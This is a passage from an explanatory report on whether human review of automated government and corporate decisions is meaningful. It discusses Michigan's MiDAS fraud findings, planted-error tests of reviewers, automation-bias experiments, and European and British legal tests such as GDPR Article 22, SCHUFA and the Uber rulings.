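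Staff could carry out every stage except generating the questionnaire, but they used the same decision rules as the computer. A consulting firm had advised the agency to have an examiner review each decision MiDAS recommended, and to send the case to a manager only if the examiner disagreed. The court's account does not establish that the agency adopted this procedure, but the advice shows how an agency can make it harder to overrule a system than to agree with it. The firm also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalty was too harsh.

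The agency stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. The director ordered this after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often, according to the same court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The agency then re-examined the cases in which claimants had been penalized and had not appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results.

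| How the agency had found fraud | Cases re-examined | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 85 per cent figure covers the completed review. The 93 per cent error rate that often appears in news reports, such as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an early batch of 22,427 cases. The agency found that 20,965 of those were not fraudulent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

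The error rate was roughly half as high in cases with human involvement, but that involvement may not be the cause. The agency did not divide the cases at random, and those it referred to an investigator may have had stronger evidence from the start. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) also reports that the second group involved contact with the claimant, so the lower error rate may have come from hearing the claimant's side.

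The review covered only people who had received a penalty, so its figures also omit every case in which an investigator cleared the claimant. This makes it impossible to work out how many errors the investigators caught. Suppose they received the same mix of cases as the computer, with 850 unfounded accusations and 150 sound ones in every 1,000. If they upheld all the sound ones, they would have had to dismiss about 732 of the unfounded ones, or 86 per cent, for 44 per cent of the remaining accusations to be wrong. But if only 44 per cent of the accusations they received were unfounded, they could have produced the same figure without dismissing any.

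Human involvement was also not always substantial. According to the court, an examiner opened a fraud case against Patti Jo Cahoo in 2014. She did not answer the questionnaire, and a year later the agency found on that basis that she had committed fraud. It demanded that she repay US$7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of US$28,380. The examiner's involvement gave her little protection if the finding followed from a rule about failing to reply.

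Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency says that most of the people whose fraud findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency's interim count of cases with staff involvement, reports that 72 per cent of the reversals concerned wages that the agency had averaged over a quarter, much as Robodebt averaged income over a year. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed this averaging. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not.

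This matters less than it might seem for judging the original review, because an investigator who accused someone of fraud without adequate evidence made a mistake even if the person was guilty. But where agency policy accepted averaged wages as evidence, a more attentive investigator would have reached the same wrong finding.

### Time records and appeals

Records of when staff opened and closed a case can show whether anyone had time to review it. MiDAS logged each change in a case's status and marked the automatic ones "batch". In the case of another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, an agency witness said an examiner had made the fraud findings. But the log marked the changes as "batch", and they had happened within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The court called it curious that the witness had not addressed this.

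Time per case can rule out a careful review more easily than it can prove one. The 20 seconds that an Israeli officer said he spent on each target would be too short to read a file, but an official who keeps a file open for an hour may not spend that hour reading it. Comparing override rates between periods is often more informative. If officials' workload doubles and their override rate halves while the cases stay much the same, they are probably catching fewer errors, whatever the true error rate is. The reported change among Spanish officers during the pandemic is worth testing this way.

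Appeals bring in a second decision-maker, but the people who appeal are not a random sample. In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period, while another 62,784 had not been appealed. Because of faulty notices, many claimants learned of the accusation only after the appeal deadline. Those who did appeal may have had stronger cases or better legal help.

The results also depend heavily on which appeals are counted. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that appeals upheld only 8 per cent of fraud findings, and calls this a 92 per cent error rate. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), judges sided with the agency in 21 per cent of appeals that did not involve fraud. The agency says judges reversed or modified 41 per cent of all its decisions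 in the year to September 2016. It adds that hearings often bring out facts it did not have, so a successful appeal does not necessarily mean the first official misjudged the file.

A lack of appeals is even weaker evidence that decisions were right. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska write in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that Poland's profiling deprived unemployed people of a right of appeal. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group that gathered statistics from 100 labour offices, recommended giving them that right.

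### Planting errors

An agency can measure h directly by planting errors, as Kasneci and Kasneci propose. It prepares outputs it knows are wrong, mixes them with ordinary cases and counts how many of the planted errors reviewers change. It must also intercept any that reviewers miss before they affect anyone. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimate of h is 80 per cent, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. To estimate f, the agency can also include outputs that experts have already confirmed as correct.

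With both figures, the ordinary override rate becomes useful, because the formula can be solved for the system's error rate:

e = (r − f) / (h − f).

Suppose that reviewers override 4 per cent of a system's outputs, or 40 in every 1,000, and that all 40 were wrong. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of errors, the system makes about 50 errors per 1,000 outputs and 10 get through. If they catch only 20 per cent, at the same override rate, the system makes about 200 errors and 160 get through.

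Testing reviewers with planted errors works only if those errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Reviewers may catch every misspelt name and still miss a plausible but false income figure. The agency also has to keep reviewers from recognising the test cases, or they will check those more carefully than the rest. Such a test could have filled part of the gap in the records of the Dutch childcare reviews, which show how often officials cleared parents but not how often the officials were right.

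Reviewers may leave a planted error in place because they miss it, or because they notice it but cannot or will not correct it, and a poor test result does not distinguish between these reasons. An officer like Colleen Taylor might have recognised a false debt planted among Robodebt's files in 2015 and still had to let it through. A Spanish officer could not correct a planted score that was too high, however obvious the mistake. The agency should therefore have reviewers record whether they think each output is right, separately from what they do about it. Officials who mark a planted error as wrong but leave it in place need more authority or a better incentive, while those who mark it as right need better information, more time or more training.

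## Experiments: what makes reviewers catch or miss errors

An agency can plant errors among its own cases to measure how many its reviewers miss. Psychologists run similar tests in the laboratory, where they can also change one condition at a time, such as the machine's reliability or the source of the advice, to see which changes make people miss more errors.

### Watching a reliable machine

The Tempe investigators drew on aviation research when they wrote that humans are very poor at monitoring automation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked 40 people to fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed.

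For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those with the changing one. When participants only had to watch the systems, they noticed the routine's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability changed.

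The failures were therefore easy enough to see, but people missed them when other work competed for their attention and the routine's behaviour had become predictable. The experiment compared constant with changing reliability, so it only indirectly supports the claim that people miss more failures when failures are rare.

A simple calculation suggests why rarity should have a similar effect. Suppose a glance at the automated system costs c in lost performance on other tasks, the chance that the system has failed since the last glance is p, and catching the failure is worth L. The glance is worthwhile if

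p × L > c.

People learn p from experience, and a machine that works for weeks teaches them that it is close to zero. They seldom experience L at all. If a test car needs rescuing once in every 10,000 glances and each rescue saves a life, every glance is worth making, but 9,999 of them will seem wasted. (These figures are invented.)

The result for people with a single task offers little reassurance about a safety operator whose main duty is to watch the road. Participants spent two hours in a laboratory with regular failures to find, whereas an operator may drive the same loop dozens of times without incident. A bored operator can also take up a second task, as Vasquez did when she put her phone in the console.

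Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research that followed in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Automation bias leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice. They argue that attention plays a central part in both complacency and automation bias.

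Their conclusion about training is easy to overstate, because a measure could halve the share of errors that reviewers miss, from 60 per cent to 30 per cent, without preventing automation bias.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

The subjects of this research were usually pilots and machine operators, and officials deciding about other people may behave differently. In *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call for research on how such biases affect government. They published three experiments from the Netherlands in 2023.

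In the first experiment, 605 people received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

This null result shows only that people did not defer more to the machine than to a human adviser. They could still have trusted both too much, and a teacher who loses a job because someone followed bad advice is harmed equally whether it came from a person or a machine.

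The second experiment, with 904 people, repeated the comparison and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. The source of the advice, an algorithm or an expert, again made no significant difference.

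Selective adherence is a serious problem for human review because the reviewer's mistakes add to the system's. If a system wrongly marks down equal numbers of minority and majority teachers, and reviewers correct more of the errors affecting majority teachers, the final decisions will discriminate against minority teachers.

The third experiment was run with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after the childcare benefits affair became a national scandal. It found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the affair had made officials more aware of discrimination and of biased algorithms.

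That is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it without a similar group of civil servants from before the scandal. Civil servants may always have been less prone to selective adherence than the public, or they may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. If the scandal was the cause, the effect may fade as people forget the scandal.

The experiments only partly match what happened at Toeslagen. Its risk model sent officials a file without recommending a decision, so officials had no advice to follow selectively. The group investigations are a closer match because staff received a tip about particular people and could see their nationality when deciding how far to pursue the tip.

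### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI system that discriminated. It asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a generic AI that discriminated, and others from an AI programmed to be fair.

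*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a case study of human oversight in which professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the Joint Research Centre's unit for policy experiments, the fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it. The choice of AI therefore did more to reduce discrimination than human oversight did.

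In an earlier account of the same project, EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice". This is compatible with the later account, because people can follow two systems equally often while following neither very often. But it makes automation bias a less likely explanation, since overseers who mostly ignored the advice were hardly deferring to it. Some of the remaining discrimination must have come from their own preferences.

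The professionals' equal treatment of the two systems also does not prove that they were careless. A recruiter who sees an AI reject one woman usually cannot tell whether it rejects women too often. That requires comparing many applicants, so Gaube and colleagues want people who look for patterns to support those who review single cases. Motives mattered too. In interviews, Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants put their company's interests before fairness, and a clearer display of the AI's bias would not have changed that.

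### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a much larger experiment with a military task. They surveyed roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

After five practice rounds with feedback, participants faced ten aircraft whose features were partly or completely obscured, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers told participants that this adviser had had "extensive testing and training" or was still in training. They also randomised whether the recommendation was right.

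Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with a recommendation. They switched more often for the human adviser than for the AI when both were described as well trained, but more often for the AI when both were described as still in training. In rounds with an AI adviser, describing it as well trained raised switching by only 1.7 percentage points.

Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on people's existing knowledge of AI. They expected people with no background in it to distrust the advice, people with a little to trust it too much, and people with a lot to judge it better. The table gives the probability of switching after AI advice predicted by their statistical models.

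| Background in AI | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The rise and fall fits the paper's theory, but the right-hand column is based on few people. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions completely correctly. People with different backgrounds in AI may also differ in other ways, so the pattern does not show that teaching someone about AI would change how they respond to it.

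A more basic difficulty is that switching does not by itself show automation bias, because changing a wrong answer to a right one also counts as a switch. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit and unobscured images, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, or 53 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Someone who can barely do a task has good reason to accept help from an adviser with extensive training, and participants had no way of knowing that the advice might be deliberately wrong.

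The overall rate is also consistent with the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice despite evidence that it deserves trust. If recommendations were right half the time, they contradicted a participant's first answer in about half the rounds, however accurate the participant was. If participants switched only when contradicted, then switching in 23 per cent of all rounds means they switched in about 46 per cent of disagreements. In the other disagreements, they kept an answer that was probably little better than a guess.

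### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Time pressure is the most likely cause of poor review in several of the cases, but its effect is hard to isolate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier research which found that complex tasks and time pressure may make people rely too much on a system. Horowitz and Kahn found that switching after AI advice rose by 3.5 percentage points in their harder rounds. But they varied the time allowed and the visibility of the aircraft together, and it is sensible to rely more on advice when the aircraft are harder to see.

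The 1993 flight simulation is better evidence on workload, because people detected failures much more reliably when they had no other tasks. It also suggests a way to keep operators alert. If people pay more attention to a machine whose reliability changes, a company could insert simulated faults into an operator's shift, which would also measure how alert the operator is. However, operators might learn to recognise the simulated faults.

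*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research that found less automation bias when people expected to answer for their decisions. The effect probably depends on what they must answer for. If managers did rank Robodebt's officers by calls made and debts raised, the officers were accountable, but in a way that would have encouraged them to let errors through. A Catalan validator who expects blame only for lowering a prisoner's risk rating has more reason to look for ratings that are too low than for ratings that are too high.

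Explanations are a popular remedy with a weaker record. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared them with what they call cognitive forcing, designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its advice. One version made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only if they asked.

In an experiment with 199 participants, the forcing designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so an agency that adopted one might face complaints from its staff. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work, so such a design might help some reviewers more than others.

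This is the best support for the preliminary decision that Ben Green suggested as a possible improvement. Answering first does not guarantee independence, since Horowitz and Kahn's participants did so and still changed many of their answers. Because all of them answered first, the experiment cannot show whether doing so made them more resistant to bad advice.

*Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) tested a milder intervention on people answering questions with a language model's help. An extra step before they could see the model's answer made them consult it less, with little effect on accuracy. But they also changed their behaviour on topics where the researchers had added no extra step. A warning about one kind of case could similarly make an official distrust sound advice in other kinds of cases.

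A presentation hosted by NASA recommends that a running system show its supervisor what it is doing. It argues that more automation helps more when the system works but causes greater problems when it fails, because the supervisor has lost track of the situation. Uber's tablet did not show that the software kept reclassifying Herzberg. A display that did might have prompted an attentive operator to brake, but reading it would have taken her eyes off the road. A sound would have let her keep watching the road, but operators might have learned to ignore it if it went off too often.

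### Noticing an error and leaving it in place

Nearly all these remedies are meant to help a person notice an error. They do little for someone who notices it but lacks the authority to correct it or fears the consequences of doing so. Some officers saw that Robodebt's figures were wrong, but their managers told them to proceed. These officers would look like people with severe automation bias in the department's statistics.

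Let d be the chance that a reviewer notices an error, and a the chance that a reviewer who has noticed it corrects it. The share of errors that reviewers catch is then

h = d × a.

In most experiments, reviewers correct nearly every error they notice (a is close to 1), because a correction takes one click and annoys nobody. If volunteers catch 60 per cent of errors, they therefore notice about 60 per cent (d is about 0.6). If officials noticed errors equally often but felt able to correct only one in ten of them, they would catch 6 per cent. Training them to notice 90 per cent of errors would raise this to only 9 per cent, while a manager who let them correct every error they noticed would raise it to 60 per cent.

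Researchers have practical reasons to concentrate on d. They can show a volunteer a wrong recommendation in a few seconds, and they know the correct answer. Quotas, hostile managers and fear of dismissal are much harder to reproduce, because online participants don't have their careers at stake and ethics committees would object to an experiment that recreated these pressures convincingly.

In 2003, failures involving the American Patriot air-defence system killed three people in two accidents. Horowitz and Kahn, who cite the accidents as an example, attribute the deaths partly to the system's errors in identifying aircraft and partly to an established practice of relying on its automated settings. The participants in their study had no such practice to follow and no commander to enforce it.

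Researchers could test some of this in a laboratory with modest penalties. They could record what participants think of each recommendation separately from what they do about it, as an agency could with planted errors. One group could correct errors with a click, while another had to write a justification or lose part of its payment for working slowly. If both groups identified the same errors but the second corrected fewer, the difference would measure the effect of the obstacle. Over a longer period, the obstacle might also make people notice fewer errors, because those who expect to be overruled have little reason to keep looking. One former Robodebt employee said they had stopped questioning decisions after burning out.

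Evidence from a real workplace is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examined a hotline in the United States where staff used a program's risk scores to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. A technical fault made the program display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding the program's recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

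These staff had real authority and could compare the score with other information about the family. The fault was accidental, so they were not behaving as participants in an experiment. The study does not show that they caught every error, and a badly wrong score may be easier to spot than a subtle bias. But it is strong evidence that officials do not inevitably defer to a computer's recommendation, and it shows that an extra approval step need not stop people from overruling a system.

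### Volunteers in place of officials, drivers and officers

Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel would identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect them to perform this task differently. A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), weakens this argument by finding that cadets at the United States Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than the general public. It is still unclear whether this comes from their training, the kind of person the academy selects or something about military organisations, and officers fighting a war may behave differently from cadets.

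The Dutch experiments also produced different results for civil servants and the public. In both comparisons, the people closer to the real job did better, so studies of the public may exaggerate how often experienced reviewers defer to a machine or follow a stereotype. Experience does not always protect reviewers, though, since Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts too.

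For drivers, laboratory experiments are more likely to overstate how well people monitor automation. Participants in a short experiment know that researchers are watching them and expect something to happen. A safety operator may drive for months without a serious failure, so complacency has much longer to develop. Unlike volunteers, drivers may be risking their own lives, but Vasquez still looked away from the road.

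The comparison is weakest for the Israeli intelligence officers. Horowitz and Kahn's participants had even less time than the 20 seconds B. described, but they had learned which features of an aircraft to check, while B. checked only the target's sex. The participants also had no superior shouting for more targets, and nobody died when they misidentified a drawing of an aircraft.

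## Legal tests: when courts and regulators count a human as having decided

Under European data-protection law, the rules that apply to a decision depend on whether a person took any real part in it. An organisation can therefore gain a good deal by having someone click "approve".

### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Denying someone a social benefit has a legal effect, and automatically refusing an online loan application is a standard example of a similarly significant effect. Although the article is worded as a right, it works as a ban that protects even people who have never heard of it.

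There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

The ban does not apply if staff genuinely take part in the decision. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that this made lawyers uneasy about the word "solely" long before any court ruled on it. A bank that paid someone to click through the computer's refusals might escape both the ban and the safeguards.

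Europe's data-protection regulators used joint guidelines, last revised in February 2018, to try to prevent nominal human review. The Spanish regulator, AEPD, quotes them in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", for example by having someone routinely apply computer-generated profiles without influencing the result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

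These conditions cover authority, skill and information, three of the five parts of capacity to intervene. They cover time indirectly, since nobody can consider data they have no time to read. They don't cover incentive, so a reviewer whose manager punishes every override might still meet them.

### A clerk with 300 files a day

Suppose a welfare agency's computer flags claims as probably fraudulent and recommends stopping the payments. A clerk approves 300 of these recommendations in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, an average of 90 seconds each without a break. Stopping a benefit has a legal effect, so Article 22 applies unless the clerk's part in the decision counts as human involvement.

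The first requirement is authority, which the clerk has if she can reject a proposal and the payments then continue, but not if a manager restores the computer's proposal after every rejection. Competence means knowing the benefit rules well enough to recognise a wrong proposal and say what should replace it.

The dispute would probably be over whether the reviewer considered the relevant data. If a typical file has 12 pages, 90 seconds allows seven and a half seconds a page, which is too little to compare a payslip with a tax record. But 90 seconds is plenty if the reviewer only has to check that a form is signed. The guidelines set no minimum time, so a court would have to consider how much time this kind of file requires.

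The reviewer's actual influence on the results also matters. If she approved 300 proposals and rejected 20 others, she evidently changed some outcomes. If she has rejected none in six months, the agency would have to argue that its fraud model never flags an honest claimant, which is hard to believe of any such model.

An average can hide differences between files. If she spends 30 seconds on each of 250 files, or 125 minutes in total, she has six and a half minutes for each of the other 50. Since Article 22 protects individuals, a court could reasonably find that she decided only those 50 cases and the rest were automated.

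If the clerk's review fails the test, the agency needs a law that authorises automated decisions of this kind. If the claimant then has a right to human intervention, passing the file to a second clerk who also has 90 seconds to review it would not satisfy that right. Under the guidelines, the second reviewer must thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the claimant has added.

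### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency whose score was at issue. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a consumer refused credit because of his score asked for an explanation of how it was calculated and for his data to be deleted. The administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

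SCHUFA had supplied a score, and the bank appeared to have made the decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) sets out the three conditions the court applied: there must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA's computers plainly produced the score automatically and refusing credit affects people, so the difficulty was whether a score could be a decision.

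The CJEU ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a third party "draws strongly" to establish, implement or terminate a contract. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks used the scores, in which a low score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal, as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

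The bank employee's involvement alone therefore did not exempt the score from Article 22. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, points out that the ruling made the agency responsible as well as the lender. This is sensible because a bank employee who sees only a score cannot explain how the agency calculated it.

"Strongly" has no numerical threshold. A bank that refuses 99 of every 100 low-scoring applicants is probably covered, but one that refuses 60 might not be. Agreement with the score should not be enough on its own, because bank staff who study an applicant's debts and independently reach the same answer are not drawing on the score, even if they agree with it every time. Officials' override rates are hard to interpret for the same reason. The CJEU did not have to resolve this problem, because it took the facts from the Wiesbaden court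 and did not examine how bank staff worked. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then went back to Wiesbaden for a ruling on whether an exemption in German law permitted the scoring.

### Symbolic review at Uber

On 4 April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing platforms Uber and Ola. The most relevant concerned drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber deactivated their accounts and notified them, that there was no personal contact, and that the drivers lost their work on the platform and much of their income. Uber told them that the decision was final, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*.

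The drivers argued that Uber's software had in effect dismissed them. Uber replied that a human had been involved. The court found that the human reviews were only "a symbolic act", according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), so the deactivations were solely automated decisions.

Because of this finding, the court ordered Uber to disclose which factors it had taken into account and how much weight each carried overall, so that the drivers could understand and challenge the accusation. It did not let Uber withhold this information as a trade secret. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had failed to comply in the case of two drivers, and the penalties came to €584,000, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* by ADCU, the drivers' union that backed the case.

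The other two rulings were about less drastic decisions. Drivers wanted to know how Uber matched them with passengers, set prices and calculated ratings, and how Ola used a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile" and allocated rides. Metikoš writes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023) that the court largely granted the drivers' requests across the three cases. In March 2021, the lower court had already required Ola to explain the logic of one fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe that as the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation.

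The Amsterdam court and the CJEU reached similar conclusions from different evidence. The Amsterdam court found weaknesses in the reviews that Uber said its staff had carried out. In SCHUFA, it was enough that banks almost always refused applicants with low scores, however diligent their employees were. An organisation that wants its human reviewers to count as having decided should therefore be ready to show what they do and that their work affects decisions.

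### The Dutch standard

SCHUFA alarmed the Dutch government, because the tax authority also used automated profiles to decide whose papers to check. The government asked the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, for advice. *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (October 2024) concluded that an agency needs no special law to let a computer choose cases for checking, provided that the choice has no significant consequences until a person has meaningfully intervened. The agency must also test the selection rules for discrimination before using them and periodically afterwards.

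Under the advice, the official must know how the selection rule works and how it influences the final decision. Otherwise, the regulator considers the decision solely automated, even though an official handled the file.

The advice gives the example of a rule that selects first-time homeowners because they often make mistakes in their tax returns. An official who knows this can check whether the homeowner made such a mistake, but an official who knows only that the computer chose the return might assume something is wrong with it and keep looking until they find something.

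In the regulator's view, selection by itself does not usually affect someone significantly if it only means answering extra questions or waiting longer for a tax assessment. But if the system automatically shares a person's risk label with other agencies, or an old selection leads to intrusive checks year after year, the effect may be significant before any official has looked at the case. The agency would then need a specific law with safeguards.

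The authority then issued general guidance for companies and public bodies. It consulted on a draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), and published the final version on 23 July 2025. The draft has chapters on human factors, technology and design, process, and governance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on tools for meaningful human intervention*. In the final version, reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The welfare clerk would therefore have to consider, say, a hospital letter explaining why a claimant missed a deadline.

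Some respondents to the consultation doubted that every system could meet such a standard. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*, they said meaningful intervention becomes impossible when nobody can understand an algorithm's data and processes. Others recommended software that explains each output, but the European Data Protection Supervisor warns in its guidance that such explanations can make people rely on a system too much. If a reviewer cannot understand how a system selects people, the safer conclusion is that an agency should not use it for decisions that require human review.

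### Britain's new rules

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles do not apply to earlier decisions.

The new law defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". The same words appear in the separate rules for law enforcement, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). Token human involvement therefore does not count, but regulators and courts are left to decide what "meaningful" means.

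The Act also changed the rules that apply when no human counts as having decided. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, describes this as a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. A British lender can now usually refuse a loan by computer alone if it tells the applicant, lets them respond and contest the decision, and provides human review on request. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive information such as health records.

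A British company therefore has less need than an EU company to disguise an automated decision with a token reviewer, but it could still use one to avoid offering the safeguards.

The ICO published its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March 2026 and planned to issue the final version that summer. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* summarises the regulator's position that the human must have the authority to change the outcome and be able to influence the decision before it takes effect. By that standard, someone who only hears complaints after a rejection has gone out has not taken part in the decision.

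Practice falls well short of this. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the ICO also spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that they often relied solely on the tools, without effective human oversight. These employers were not a random sample, so the finding does not show how common the problem is among all employers.

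### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates the design of "high-risk" AI systems, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR regulates decisions. Makers of these systems must build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 14 covers people who stand by to intervene as well as people who review individual cases.

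It does not yet apply, because lawmakers postponed the start date in an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. For stand-alone systems used in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, they begin on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

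Article 22 may also change. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR in a separate package, which is still under negotiation according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law firm Freshfields expects an agreement in the first half of 2027.

### Paperwork and proof

Critics object that an organisation can satisfy such tests on paper by writing a policy that gives reviewers authority, sending them on a course and adding a box for them to tick. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes an example from the European Data Protection Supervisor in which advisers formally had the most important thing the law requires, the authority to override a system's classifications. Heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often kept them from using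 it effectively.

Courts and regulators can ask for more than the policy. Computers record a great deal about how people use them. The table shows how courts and regulators could use these records to test an organisation's claims about its reviewers.

| Claim | Record that could test it | Why the record might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers may reject a proposal | Number of rejections, and how many managers reversed | A very accurate system needs few rejections |
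| Reviewers read the file | Which documents they opened, and for how long | An open document may be unread |
| Reviewers can recognise errors | Results of tests with planted errors | The planted errors may be easier than real ones |
| Review comes before the decision takes effect | Times of the approval and of the resulting letter or payment | One click may have approved a whole batch |

No single record is conclusive, but it is hard to fake all of them consistently. In Michigan, the benefit system's log cast doubt on testimony that an examiner had made the fraud findings. The Amsterdam ruling shows that a judge need not accept a company's description of its reviews.

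The first weakness of this reply is that somebody has to demand the records, and few people who lose a benefit or a job can afford to sue. The Dutch regulator helps here by advising that an agency must be able to account for how its process works, so that the person selected can defend themselves in court. If judges treated missing records as evidence of an automated decision, organisations would have good reason to keep them.

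Organisations adapt to whatever a court measures. A manager who knows that judges look at timings can make staff keep each file open for five minutes. A manager who has read the SCHUFA judgment can have staff approve every third low-scoring applicant at random, so that a low score no longer leads to refusal in almost all cases. Tests that plant errors among the system's proposals are harder to game, because a reviewer who rejects proposals at random will miss most of the errors. Neither Article 22 nor the 2018 guidelines requires organisations to run such tests.

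### How far the laws reach into the four cases

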